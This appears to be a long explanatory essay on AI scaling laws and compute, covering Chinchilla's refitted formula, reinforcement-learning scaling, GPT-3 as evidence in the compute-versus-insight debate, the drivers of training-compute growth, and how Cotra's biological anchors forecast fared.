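DeepMind's own fit had errors too. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from the colours in one of DeepMind's published charts and refitted the formula, getting an irreducible loss of 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. DeepMind's margins of error were so narrow that achieving them would have required over 600,000 training runs. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed that the errors arose because the fitting program had stopped too early. The original formula gave an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team had trained Chinchilla on 20. The corrected formula gives about 20 and shrinks the predicted gain of Chinchilla over Gopher to about 0.03 nats. The main conclusion still held, and *Evaluating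 the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that it withstands sizeable errors in the inputs.

Returns to compute also look larger when measured on the reducible loss, the part above the floor. Pearce and Song compare Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.057, from a version of the fit without the batch-size correction, with one of 0.178 for the reducible loss. With the larger exponent, ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss, and halving it takes about 50 times the compute. The total loss may be impossible to halve, however much compute is used. For example, a model with a loss of 2 nats and a floor of 1.8 can improve by only 0.2 nats. Saying that halving the loss takes a million times the compute, or that it takes fifty times, can therefore describe much the same data, so anyone quoting either figure should say which loss they mean.

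### What a fixed recipe can and cannot show

With a fixed recipe, then, more compute improves performance predictably. This is evidence for the view that compute sets the pace of progress. Kaplan and colleagues saw no stall across eight orders of magnitude. If progress depended on a steady supply of new ideas, one might have expected a single design to stall after one or two, until somebody improved it.

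Scaling curves can't show that the recipe doesn't matter, because the researchers deliberately held it constant. A farmer who plants one variety of wheat and changes only the fertiliser can learn a lot about fertiliser, but won't find out whether another variety would yield twice as much.

Kaplan and colleagues varied the depth and width of their networks while keeping the number of parameters the same. Even when the ratio of width to depth changed by a factor of 40, the loss moved by only a few percent. This is weak evidence that architecture is unimportant, though readers often cite it for that claim. The test compared only transformers with one another, and a few percent of loss corresponds to a lot of compute. When the exponent is 0.05, reducing the loss by 3% takes about 1.8 times the compute.

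The same study also compared architectures. The team trained some LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, on the same data. These matched transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones. This side experiment didn't measure how much compute the better design saved. Still, the choice of architecture made a visible difference, although people cite the study for the view that architecture makes little difference.

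The correction by Hoffmann and colleagues is another example, because it produced a better model from the same compute by changing the recipe. (A later section estimates the size of the gain.) The flawed OpenAI result that it corrected also shows that a close fit can give the wrong exponent. When Porian and colleagues reproduced that result, their straight line accounted for at least 99.8% of the variation in the points, but the exponent was still badly off because settings that nobody had adjusted for small models systematically distorted the results. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 scaling-law papers, finds that conclusions shift with the experimental setup and the fitting method.

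No accepted theory predicts where the scaling laws stop holding. Kaplan and colleagues compared them to the ideal gas law, which engineers used before physicists could derive it from the motion of molecules, and admitted that they had no such derivation. Their equations contradicted each other at around 10^24 FLOP, where the loss predicted from compute fell below the lowest loss possible with the amount of training text they assumed. Gopher used a little over half that much compute. The contradiction arose because they assumed training text would grow too slowly relative to compute, which Hoffmann and colleagues later corrected. The Hoffmann formula assumes that a model is trained on nearly all its text only once, so it doesn't cover a developer who has run out of new text.

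Finally, scaling laws relate loss to compute, not time. A scaling law gives the improvement from ten times more compute, but not whether that increase will take one year or ten, or whether it will come from cheaper chips or bigger budgets. It implies that if the training recipe stayed fixed, loss could keep falling at a steady rate only while compute grew exponentially. The scaling curves don't show how far the recipe did stay fixed.

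### Pre-training since Chinchilla

Scaling laws still give a good description of pre-training, a model's first pass over a large body of text. In 2026 Marin, an open research project, released a family of models called Delphi to test how far beyond the fitted data a scaling law could predict. According to the page for one of them, Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the team fitted a law to small models, published a forecast, and then trained a model with 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, using about 300 times as much compute as the fit had. The forecast was within 0.2% of the model's actual loss. Publishing the forecast in advance makes it much stronger evidence than a fit made afterwards, because researchers who already know the result can usually find a curve that matches it.

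The success depended partly on Delphi's recipe, which includes rules for changing the learning rate and other settings as models grow, so that every model gets roughly equal treatment. It also depended on the fitting method. *Meta Models* (2026) compared methods on Delphi's seven largest runs. A plain Chinchilla formula fitted to the smaller runs missed by 0.149 nats on average, while the team's own forecast missed by 0.018. The larger error is more than twice the predicted gain of Chinchilla over Gopher, though the two figures come from different test texts.

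The method also works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted the same kind of law to models of particle collisions and predicted to within one percent the loss of five larger models, trained with up to 113 times the compute used in the fit.

These tests are modest in scale. Delphi's largest run used 10^23 FLOP, about a sixth of what DeepMind used to train Gopher, so it doesn't show whether the lines stay straight at the budgets of today's leading companies. Those companies also have reasons to depart from the compute-optimal rule of 20 tokens per parameter, which minimises loss for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers now deliberately train many models on far more text than is compute-optimal, because a smaller model is cheaper to use.

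### Loss and abilities

People buy language models for useful tasks, and loss doesn't directly measure how well a model does them. Kaplan and colleagues said it would be important to check whether lower loss led to better results on such tasks, and warned that smooth improvement in loss could hide qualitative changes. They compared this improvement to economic growth, which looks smooth in total and doesn't show the inventions behind it.

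On average, lower loss goes with better benchmark scores. Chinchilla's predicted loss was a few hundredths of a nat lower than Gopher's, and it scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. But it did worse than Gopher on four of the MMLU subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics.

Abilities can also appear abruptly while loss falls smoothly. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model must get every one right. If it succeeds at each step half the time, it solves about one problem in a thousand. At 80% per step it solves 11%, and at 95% it solves 60%. The final score alone would show almost no progress for a long time and then a leap. The Delphi models' scores on standard tests similarly stay close to chance below about 10^21 FLOP, even as the probability they give to the right answers climbs steadily.

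Marin's team therefore forecasts test scores in two steps. It first predicts the probability that a model will assign to correct answers, which changes smoothly with compute, and then converts that probability into a score using a curve fitted to other groups' models. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tries another approach for tests on which every small model scores zero. The researchers give the models part of the solution as a hint, fit one law to both compute and the amount of help, and use it to predict how larger models will do with no help.

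Both methods are meant to address the difficulty of predicting performance on particular tasks. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* still describes doing this reliably as a challenge, and *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* found that results on many tasks bend in ways that a simple power law can't fit. A developer can forecast the loss of a model 300 times larger quite well, but the claim that existing methods plus more compute are enough is about what such a model could do, and forecasts of that are much less reliable. For a task that no current model can do at all, there may be nothing to extrapolate from.

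### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Since 2024, developers have put much of their additional compute into reinforcement learning after pre-training and into inference, which is running the model to produce answers. In this reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. At inference, reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and longer chains use more compute.

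Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) looking for a scaling law for reinforcement learning. They measured the pass rate, the share of attempts at unseen mathematics problems that succeed. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, and they found that an S-shaped curve fitted better than a power law:

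gain = (A − R) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, R is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, the model has made 91% of its total gain by ten times M and 99% by a hundred times M, so further compute adds very little.

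The team tested the formula by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and predicting the next 50,000. The prediction closely matched the results, but it extrapolated only twofold, compared with 300-fold for Delphi. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), fitted curves similarly gave reliable forecasts in mathematics up to about twice the compute, and noisier ones in coding and planning.

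The ceiling is the most interesting part for the dispute over compute and insight. Khatri and colleagues found that different recipes levelled off at different heights. Using more precise numbers for the arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. If the fitted curve is right, no amount of extra compute would have closed that gap with the worse recipe. Many other popular adjustments only changed how fast a model approached its ceiling. Some methods that looked better with little compute ended up worse with a lot of it, which the team presents as a case of the bitter lesson. That is a fair description, but the higher ceiling came from a better idea, not from more compute.

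*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, identifies the size of the starting model as the factor with the largest effect in these experiments. A much larger model used a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute to overtake one with 8 billion parameters.

Researchers disagree about how much of the gain is new ability. Cheng and colleagues let models try each problem up to 1,024 times. After reinforcement learning, models usually did better on a single attempt but, especially in mathematics, solved fewer problems across all 1,024 than before. Training seems to have made them more likely to use approaches they already had and less likely to use some rarer ones. One exception was a planning task where the original model rarely succeeded. Training raised the share of problems solved there from 3.8% to 9.9% in a single attempt and from 34% to 51% in 1,024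 attempts.

Scores also rise along a regular curve as models reason for longer. OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, plot scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, against the logarithm of compute. Using around 100 times more compute to answer raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. In a later chart for o1's successor, o3, the score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute. So, at least on this test, reinforcement learning needed about 10,000 times more compute to produce the improvement that longer reasoning produced with about 100 times more.

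Reinforcement learning and longer thinking also cost developers money in different ways. Scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap at first because developers used so little of it. Khatri and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero using only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Ten times as much reinforcement learning would have added about a third to the total training bill. Once a developer spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies that bill by 5.5. Training is a one-time expense, but a model that thinks a hundred times longer costs about a hundred times more for every question.

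No single scaling law yet covers the whole training process. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) notes that pre-training laws take the later use of a model as given, while laws for reinforcement learning take the starting model as given. Its researchers train chess models first on human play and then with reinforcement learning, to find out how a developer should divide a limited budget between the two stages.

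## GPT-3 as a test of the two views

A scaling law predicts the loss of a larger model built to the same recipe. In May 2020 OpenAI reported what such a model, GPT-3, could do. Its recipe was nearly the same as that of OpenAI's earlier language model, GPT-2, but it was more than a hundred times larger. If AI progress had depended mainly on new ideas, a much larger copy of an existing model should have been disappointing.

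### What OpenAI changed

As Brown, Mann and colleagues explain in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), GPT-3 has the same architecture as GPT-2 with one exception. Transformers relate each token to earlier ones through a step called attention, and in alternating layers of GPT-3 this step covers only nearby tokens. The training text changed more than the architecture did. OpenAI filtered a huge crawl of the web for quality, removed duplicates, and added books and Wikipedia. The figure below for GPT-2's text comes from *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), which describes the two models as functionally similar.

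| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Training text | 40 GB | 570 GB of filtered web pages, plus other sources |
| Perplexity on Penn Treebank, a standard set of older texts (lower is better) | 35.8 | 20.5 |
| CoQA, questions about a passage (score out of 100) | 55 | 81.5 |
| Natural Questions, factual questions answered from memory | 4% | 14.6% |

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the fall from 35.8 to 20.5 means the loss dropped by about 0.56 nats. Compute per token grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so it rose about 117-fold. Training GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens took roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

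Model size and the quantity and quality of the training text all changed between the two models, so the table can't show which mattered most. OpenAI also trained seven smaller models alongside GPT-3, the smallest with 125 million parameters, which allow a cleaner comparison. All eight trained on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture of text. Loss continued to follow Kaplan and colleagues' power law over another two orders of magnitude of compute, with at most a slight departure, and scores on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with size.

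### Learning from a few examples

Before GPT-3, researchers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, that is, training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 without further training. In few-shot learning, the researcher writes out solved examples, typically 10 to 100, and then an unsolved one, and the model continues the text with its parameters unchanged. For translation, the examples might be English sentences paired with French ones. One-shot learning uses one example, and zero-shot uses none. The GPT-3 scores in the table are zero-shot.

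GPT-3's most striking result was on LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. It scored 76.2% with no examples and 86.4% with several, compared with a previous best of 68.0%. Other researchers had recently noticed that doubling a model's size added only 1.5 points on this test, and had concluded that adding orders of magnitude more hardware and data was "not the path forward".

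The examples helped only models that were large enough. They cut the smallest model's accuracy on LAMBADA by almost 20 points and raised GPT-3's by 10. But they also let a version with 2.7 billion parameters beat the previous record holder, which had 17 billion, so a better way of posing the question mattered more there than a sixfold difference in size.

On the trivia test TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 71.2% when given examples, compared with 60.5% for the best fine-tuned model that also answered from memory. On Natural Questions it scored only 29.9%, below the 36.6% of the fine-tuned model, which had 11 billion parameters. GPT-3 also did poorly at judging whether one sentence follows from another. A bug left some test questions in the training text, and retraining would have cost too much, but Brown and colleagues estimated that the overlap made little difference on most tests.

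The pseudonymous blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, doubted that GPT-3's few-shot scores showed much new ability. A larger model may score higher because it is better at the task or at identifying the intended task, and a few-shot score mixes the two. On most tasks, GPT-3 did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, an older model about 500 times smaller. Nost concluded that scaling mostly made existing abilities more reliable and easier to bring out.

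This is a good objection to the measurements, but it understates the result, because GPT-3, unlike BERT, did not need separate training for each task. Nost also expected that larger models would never be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. That forecast was wrong, since later language models became very good at mathematics and programming, though by then developers had added reinforcement learning as well as scale. Nost published the piece as an unfinished draft and had already stopped endorsing parts of it.

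### The scaling hypothesis

The independent writer Gwern Branwen drew a much bolder conclusion in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). In its strong form, the hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data. This comes close to the claim that existing methods plus more compute are enough. He attributed to DeepMind a weak form that leaves plenty of room for insight, in which researchers still have to invent the right algorithms for a system made of parts, roughly like the brain, and large amounts of compute help them search.

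Branwen's argument for the strong form starts from what a model must learn in order to predict text. Models learn letter frequencies and spelling first, which reduces the loss a great deal. Later gains are tiny on average but require more understanding. A model that always matches "she" to a woman's name does less than 0.02 bits per character better than one that guesses. People predict English with a loss of about 0.7 bits per character, and Branwen put the gap between models and people at over 0.4 bits. He argued that this gap must contain everything models still got wrong, including cause and effect, people's motives, and whether ice cream in a freezer melts.

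Branwen admitted that this had never convinced him by itself. Closing the gap might have required more text than exists, or an entirely different architecture. GPT-3 changed his mind because he had expected the curves to start bending by about 100 billion parameters, and they didn't.

He also tried to estimate the gain from a further step, but mixed up his units. He compared GPT-2's loss of 3.3 bits with GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats and concluded that the loss had halved. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so the fall was about a quarter. He calculated that a thousand times more compute would cut the loss by a further 28%, to 1.24. The correction helps his case, because that step now looks as big as the last one instead of smaller. However, his formula set no lower limit on the loss, and DeepMind later estimated a limit of 1.69 nats for its own training text. Figures for different texts aren't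 strictly comparable, but a loss of 1.24 was probably out of reach.

Loss was also the only thing anyone had forecast. Branwen knew of nobody who had predicted, with numbers, that few-shot learning would appear at GPT-3's size, and he did not know what abilities the next reduction in loss would bring.

He was less inclined to think a lack of compute was holding the field back than his reputation as a compute enthusiast suggests. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10^15 operations a second), only about twice OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero. He put the cost at around $5 million, which several companies could easily have afforded, but he thought they lacked the conviction that it would work. If he was right, the date of GPT-3 depended on a few people's willingness to spend, rather than on the price of chips or a missing algorithm.

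In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (May 2022), he found that the curves had still not bent and credited the field's progress almost entirely to hardware and better use of it. He has since added notes on how his predictions turned out. After DeepMind's Chinchilla result, he expected parameter counts to stop growing and developers to train models of existing size more fully. He says his most important mistake was predicting that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. The success of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, ended that caution within months. He had also expected scale alone to make image models resistant to deliberately misleading pictures, which he described in a 2025 note as "not yet proven".

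### What Yudkowsky conceded in 2021

Yudkowsky discussed GPT-3 in a series of written conversations in 2021. In one of them, *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, asked why he treated GPT-3 as support for his view. Each GPT model had been much better than the last with little change in architecture. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who had both worked at OpenAI, had expected this improvement, and the scaling laws had predicted GPT-3's performance before it existed.

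Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 was "noticeable evidence" for Amodei's and Christiano's views, because they had predicted its success more narrowly than he had. But he thought people could easily give such evidence too much weight. Someone who bets that a trend will continue usually wins a little, but loses much more when it stops. He recalled that around 2000 people had been just as impressed by the steady rise in processor clock speeds, which then levelled off.

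He also warned about models still to come. If a model with ten trillion parameters turned out to be impressive, people would credit its size, but developers would have been improving their algorithms over the same years and would have put those improvements into their largest models. The news would look much the same, he said, if the progress were "60% algorithms and 40% params". This is a serious problem for anyone who reads the history of famous models as a record of what compute can do. It applies much less to GPT-3, because OpenAI had changed little besides the model's size and had trained smaller models for comparison.

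The scaling laws had held over eight or nine orders of magnitude with the architecture fixed. That made Carl Shulman, a researcher who broadly shared Christiano's view, fairly confident about the next couple of orders of magnitude, but not about another ten.

Yudkowsky and Shulman also discussed GPT-4 before it existed. Yudkowsky reasoned that a developer might spend ten times as much on it as on GPT-3 and gain another factor of three from better algorithms and lower costs, which would give it about thirty times the effective power. He would not have been very surprised if its benchmark scores had followed the trend on the graphs while it seemed hardly any smarter in conversation. Shulman expected the scores and people's impressions to keep improving together.

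Shulman was right. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and was plainly smarter to talk to. By Yudkowsky's own reasoning, that was another small win for those who trusted the trend. But it was unclear how much of the improvement came from compute, because OpenAI kept GPT-4's design secret and its chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the improvement to a hundred little things, the kind of mixture Yudkowsky had warned about.

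Shulman had also said that a huge, sudden jump in programming or on problems from the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for undergraduates, would convince him that Yudkowsky was right if it came from one group's discovery and not from more compute. Yudkowsky agreed that such jumps were more likely on his own view, though he didn't predict any within three years. The reasoning models that OpenAI introduced in 2024 come closest to Shulman's description but fit only part of it. A new training method quickly raised scores in both fields, but the gains also took large increases in compute, and competitors had similar models within months.

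### Scoring the old debate

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn scored side predictions from the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky by how much the following fifteen years would have surprised a believer in each man's view. Yudkowsky won on Cyc, the hand-built knowledge base, and narrowly on whether AI would arrive before emulated brains. Hanson won on whether AI systems would come to share designs and learned content, and on whether improvements in one project would help others. He also won on compute, because the compute used in large training runs had doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020, and this growth had nearly always been central to the better results. 1a3orn gave Hanson a slight lead overall, but added that algorithms and data had probably become bigger obstacles than compute for the richest companies.

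GPT-3 was harder to score. Yudkowsky has claimed it as a success for his view because a simple architecture worked across many subjects, but 1a3orn found no clear prediction of this in the debate. GPT-3 also depended on an enormous amount of human writing, which seems to support Hanson's emphasis on content.

In the comments, Christiano said he thought Hanson had been obviously more right about the importance of compute, massive capital investment, and large projects that sell their output to the world. He thought Yudkowsky had been obviously more right about very general architectures and about AI arriving soon. This seems fairer than naming a single winner, because it separates what advanced AI costs from how simple its design can be.

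The best dissent came from a commenter who imagined sending researchers in 2008 either a stock of H100s, the leading AI chips of 2023, or the papers. The commenter thought the researchers would still have needed many years to reach GPT-3 with the chips, but could have had a small working GPT, of perhaps 6 billion parameters, in under a year with the papers. On this account, most of the delay came from thinking up experiments, writing the code and making sense of the results.

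The fastest supercomputer of 2008 had just reached one petaflop per second. A rough calculation from GPT-3's own figures suggests that, at full speed, it would have taken about 140 days to train the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 and 3,640 days, or about ten years, to train the full model. The commenter was about right for the smaller model, assuming access to the world's fastest computer, but wrong for GPT-3 itself. 1a3orn replied that the main parts of the image network AlexNet had been old too, and asked for an example of an important success that had needed little compute.

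### How far GPT-3 should move anyone

A small calculation with illustrative numbers shows why GPT-3 is much better evidence for some versions of the compute-paced view than for others. Suppose that in early 2020 a reader divides her belief among three positions.

| Position | Belief before | Chance of results like GPT-3's if the position is true | Belief after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-level AI needs a lot of compute but no further insight | 10% | 90% | 24% |
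| It needs a lot of compute and a further insight | 40% | 60% | 63% |
| A modest computer is enough with the right insight, and extra hardware hardly helps without it | 50% | 10% | 13% |

To get the last column, she multiplies the two numbers before it in each row, which gives 0.09, 0.24 and 0.05, and divides each product by their sum, 0.38. Compute is necessary under both of the first two positions, so her belief that it is necessary rises from 50% to 87%. Her belief that no further insight is needed rises only from 10% to 24%.

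Even that smaller rise comes mostly from the third position becoming much less likely. A reader who was already sure that compute was necessary would have given the first position 20% and the second 80%, and GPT-3 would have moved her only to 27% and 73%. GPT-3's success does little to rule out a missing idea, because that idea may matter only for abilities that GPT-3 was never going to have.

The strong result depends on the 10% in the third row, which describes Yudkowsky's position in 2008. He believed that a modest computer was enough and that more hardware does little for a bad algorithm. GPT-3 is strong evidence against the second belief and much weaker evidence against the first. In another of the 2021 conversations, among Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute pointed out that whether some algorithm could reason like a scientist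 without much compute is a fact about the world. Such an algorithm could exist even if a wasteful method also works. For a reader who believes in such a shortcut but expects brute force to work too, the 10% might be 50%, and GPT-3 would raise her belief that compute is necessary only from 50% to 57%.

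## What drove the growth in compute, and how a forecast built on it fared

Sutton attributed the bitter lesson to one cause, the exponentially falling price of computation. GPT-3 already fits that explanation badly. In the fifteen months between GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's training compute rose about 160-fold by Epoch AI's estimates, mostly because OpenAI spent more. The computation a dollar could buy probably didn't even double in that time.

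### Where the compute came from

A training run's compute is the product of the dollar value of the hardware used, the computation per second that each dollar of hardware provides, and the length of the run. The cost of a run depends on both the hardware and the time, because a longer run ties up the chips for longer.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of measurements updated in November 2026, reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. The cost of training has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, and the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Multiplying these two factors gives about 5.2, close to the reported growth in compute. In a separate breakdown, Epoch AI found that training runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.53 a year since 2018. Dividing 3.5 by 1.53 gives a factor of about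 2.3 a year for growth in the amount of hardware in use.

| Factor | Growth per year | Share of the growth in compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dollars' worth of hardware in use | 2.3 times | 50% |
| Length of training runs | 1.53 times | 26% |
| Computation per dollar | 1.49 times | 24% |

Spending on hardware and time accounts for about three quarters of the growth in compute, measured in factors of ten, and cheaper computation for about one quarter. These shares are rough because the rates used to calculate them cover different years.

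The same calculation works for the whole period since 2012. AlexNet, that year's breakthrough image network, took about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP to train. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26, the most of any training run that Epoch AI lists and about a billion times as much as AlexNet. If computation per dollar grew by a factor of 1.49 a year throughout, cheaper computation accounts for a factor of about 160, or a little over two of the nine orders of magnitude, and higher spending accounts for the remaining factor of about 6.5 million.

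The rate of 1.49 may be wrong for the earlier years. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), which uses Epoch AI's data to revise an existing forecast, estimates that hardware value improves by 35% to 60% a year. At those rates, spending still accounts for about 70% to 80% of the growth since 2012. Cheaper computation would account for half of the growth only if the amount a dollar buys had grown by a factor of 2.25 every year.

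Sutton can fairly reply that today's models needed cheap chips. According to an Epoch AI estimate cited in the discussion of Crox's post, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million to train. At 2012 prices the same run would have cost over $50 billion, and it is hard to imagine anyone paying that. But chips had been getting cheaper for decades before anyone spent heavily on training neural networks. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* suggests that compute took off because developers realised that deep learning gave good results when they scaled it up. On that account, developers spent more because they had evidence that deep learning worked, and falling prices made it affordable.

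### Budgets can jump or stall

A board can triple or freeze a budget in one meeting, while chips improve only as fast as manufacturers can design and build new ones. Progress that depends on compute may therefore be less steady than the trend in chip prices.

Chip performance per dollar hasn't improved perfectly steadily either. Epoch AI found that it was nearly flat through mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But budgets have varied much more. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The spending covers both training and serving customers.

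A developer can also make one run much larger without buying any chips. The $400 million spent on GPT-4.5 was less than 6% of the $7 billion that OpenAI spent on compute in 2024. A company that put half of that budget into a single run could make it almost nine times as large as GPT-4.5's. DeepMind did something similar with two versions of AlphaGo. Epoch AI leaves them out of its trend for leading models because they used so much compute that including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards.

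Growth can slow for practical reasons too. Epoch AI thinks the trend may have slowed once training runs passed about 10^22 FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters of chips, though it isn't confident in this explanation. Such clusters now fill data centres like the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, which has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost about $35 billion. The largest that Epoch AI knew of in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so if funding stopped, compute could keep growing for a while as companies finished the sites already under construction.

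Several limits are close enough to matter:

- **Chip supply.** Training compute has grown 5 times a year, but the computing power of new chips now grows only 2.5 times a year. Longer runs make up part of the difference. For the rest, the largest runs have to take a growing share of the world's chips, which can't continue indefinitely.
- **Time.** A developer who trains for too long risks being overtaken by a rival who starts later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI warns that an end to the lengthening of runs could slow compute growth after 2027. At the rates in the table, growth would fall from 5.2 to about 3.4 times a year.
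- **Power.** Crox puts the point where energy could seriously obstruct training at around 10^29 FLOP, which is 200 times Grok 4. At 5 times a year, developers would get there in late 2028. Epoch AI is more optimistic and expects current trends to continue through 2030.
- **Money.** Crox estimates that spending can grow at its present pace only until about 2030. After that, a leading company would need hundreds of billions of dollars for each new generation's training, and about as much again to serve the model to customers.

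If budgets for the largest training runs stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as chips improved. A tenfold increase would take almost six years, compared with about seventeen months now. The view that compute sets the pace of AI progress would then predict much slower progress, even though chip prices were falling as fast as before.

### The biological anchors forecast

If compute sets the pace of AI progress, forecasting compute should make it possible to forecast AI. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the idea to Moravec's 1988 forecast, which put human-level AI in 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

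The most thorough attempt was a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. She estimated the compute needed to train a mind, which is far more than it takes to run one. She was forecasting transformative AI, which AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview with her, explains as AI that makes the economy grow about ten times faster. The writer Scott Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, summarised her method. With some detail added, it goes like this:

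1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does.
2. Estimate how much compute it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train a neural network that does as much. Nobody knew the answer, so Cotra used several guesses, the "anchors" of the title. Some differed in whether the system had to learn to plan over seconds or over years. The largest took all the computation that animals' nervous systems had done in the course of evolution.
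3. Give each guess a weight. Epoch AI explains that Cotra spread 90% over the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.
4. Reduce the requirement each year to allow for better algorithms.
5. Project how much compute the largest project could afford each year, given falling prices and growing budgets.
6. For each year, work out how much of the weight lies on requirements that the project could afford. This gives the probability of transformative AI by that year.

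Cotra's forecast gave roughly a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050 (Cotra 2022, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*). She had warned at the start, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, that the numbers were "very much in flux". By 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, compared the report to Moravec's failed forecast. He argued that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at that level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot available computing power on a graph, but knowledge is much harder to measure, and "we know almost nothing" about the computing power needed at a given level of knowledge. Ignorance of any one of the three is enough to ruin the forecast.

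He also expected a new paradigm to make the calculation obsolete. If deep learning would take until the 2050s to produce human-level AI, researchers would have thirty years to find something better, which might not be just a more efficient version of the old method. Alexander compares this to aeroplanes, which nobody could build in 1900 but people could in 1920. An engineer who measured steady improvements in balloons would have learned very little about when aeroplanes would become possible.

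Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that he saw the report as a tool for informing estimates, not a complete forecast. That is a reasonable way to use it, but it does not resolve the objection about the unknown requirement.

A forecasting tournament shows how much Cotra's forecast depends on the amount of compute she assumes transformative AI requires. The tournament's "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting many kinds of events, predicted compute prices and spending. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put those predictions into Cotra's model and got about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. Asked directly, the median superforecaster gave 3.75%. Evidently, they either didn't believe that being able to afford the compute in Cotra's anchors would be enough, or hadn't thought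 through what their predictions implied in her model.

### How the forecast fared

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, published in early 2026, Alexander compared the forecast's inputs, and those of a 2023 successor by Tom Davidson, with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and on computation per dollar, so in effect they had foreseen the boom in data centres. They had not accounted for the fact that training runs would get longer. Their worst mistake was on algorithmic progress, which they assumed would make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while the measured rate was about 3 times a year.

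Cotra had said she spent the least time on this input. She relied mainly on a paper by Hernandez and Brown on image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. She then lowered the rate, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but had no transformative system to practise on. Her reasoning was sensible, but lowering the rate explains only about a third of the error, measured in factors of ten. The rest comes from the gap between 1.7 and 3 times a year, which Alexander attributes to AlexNet being an easy target with less room for improvement.

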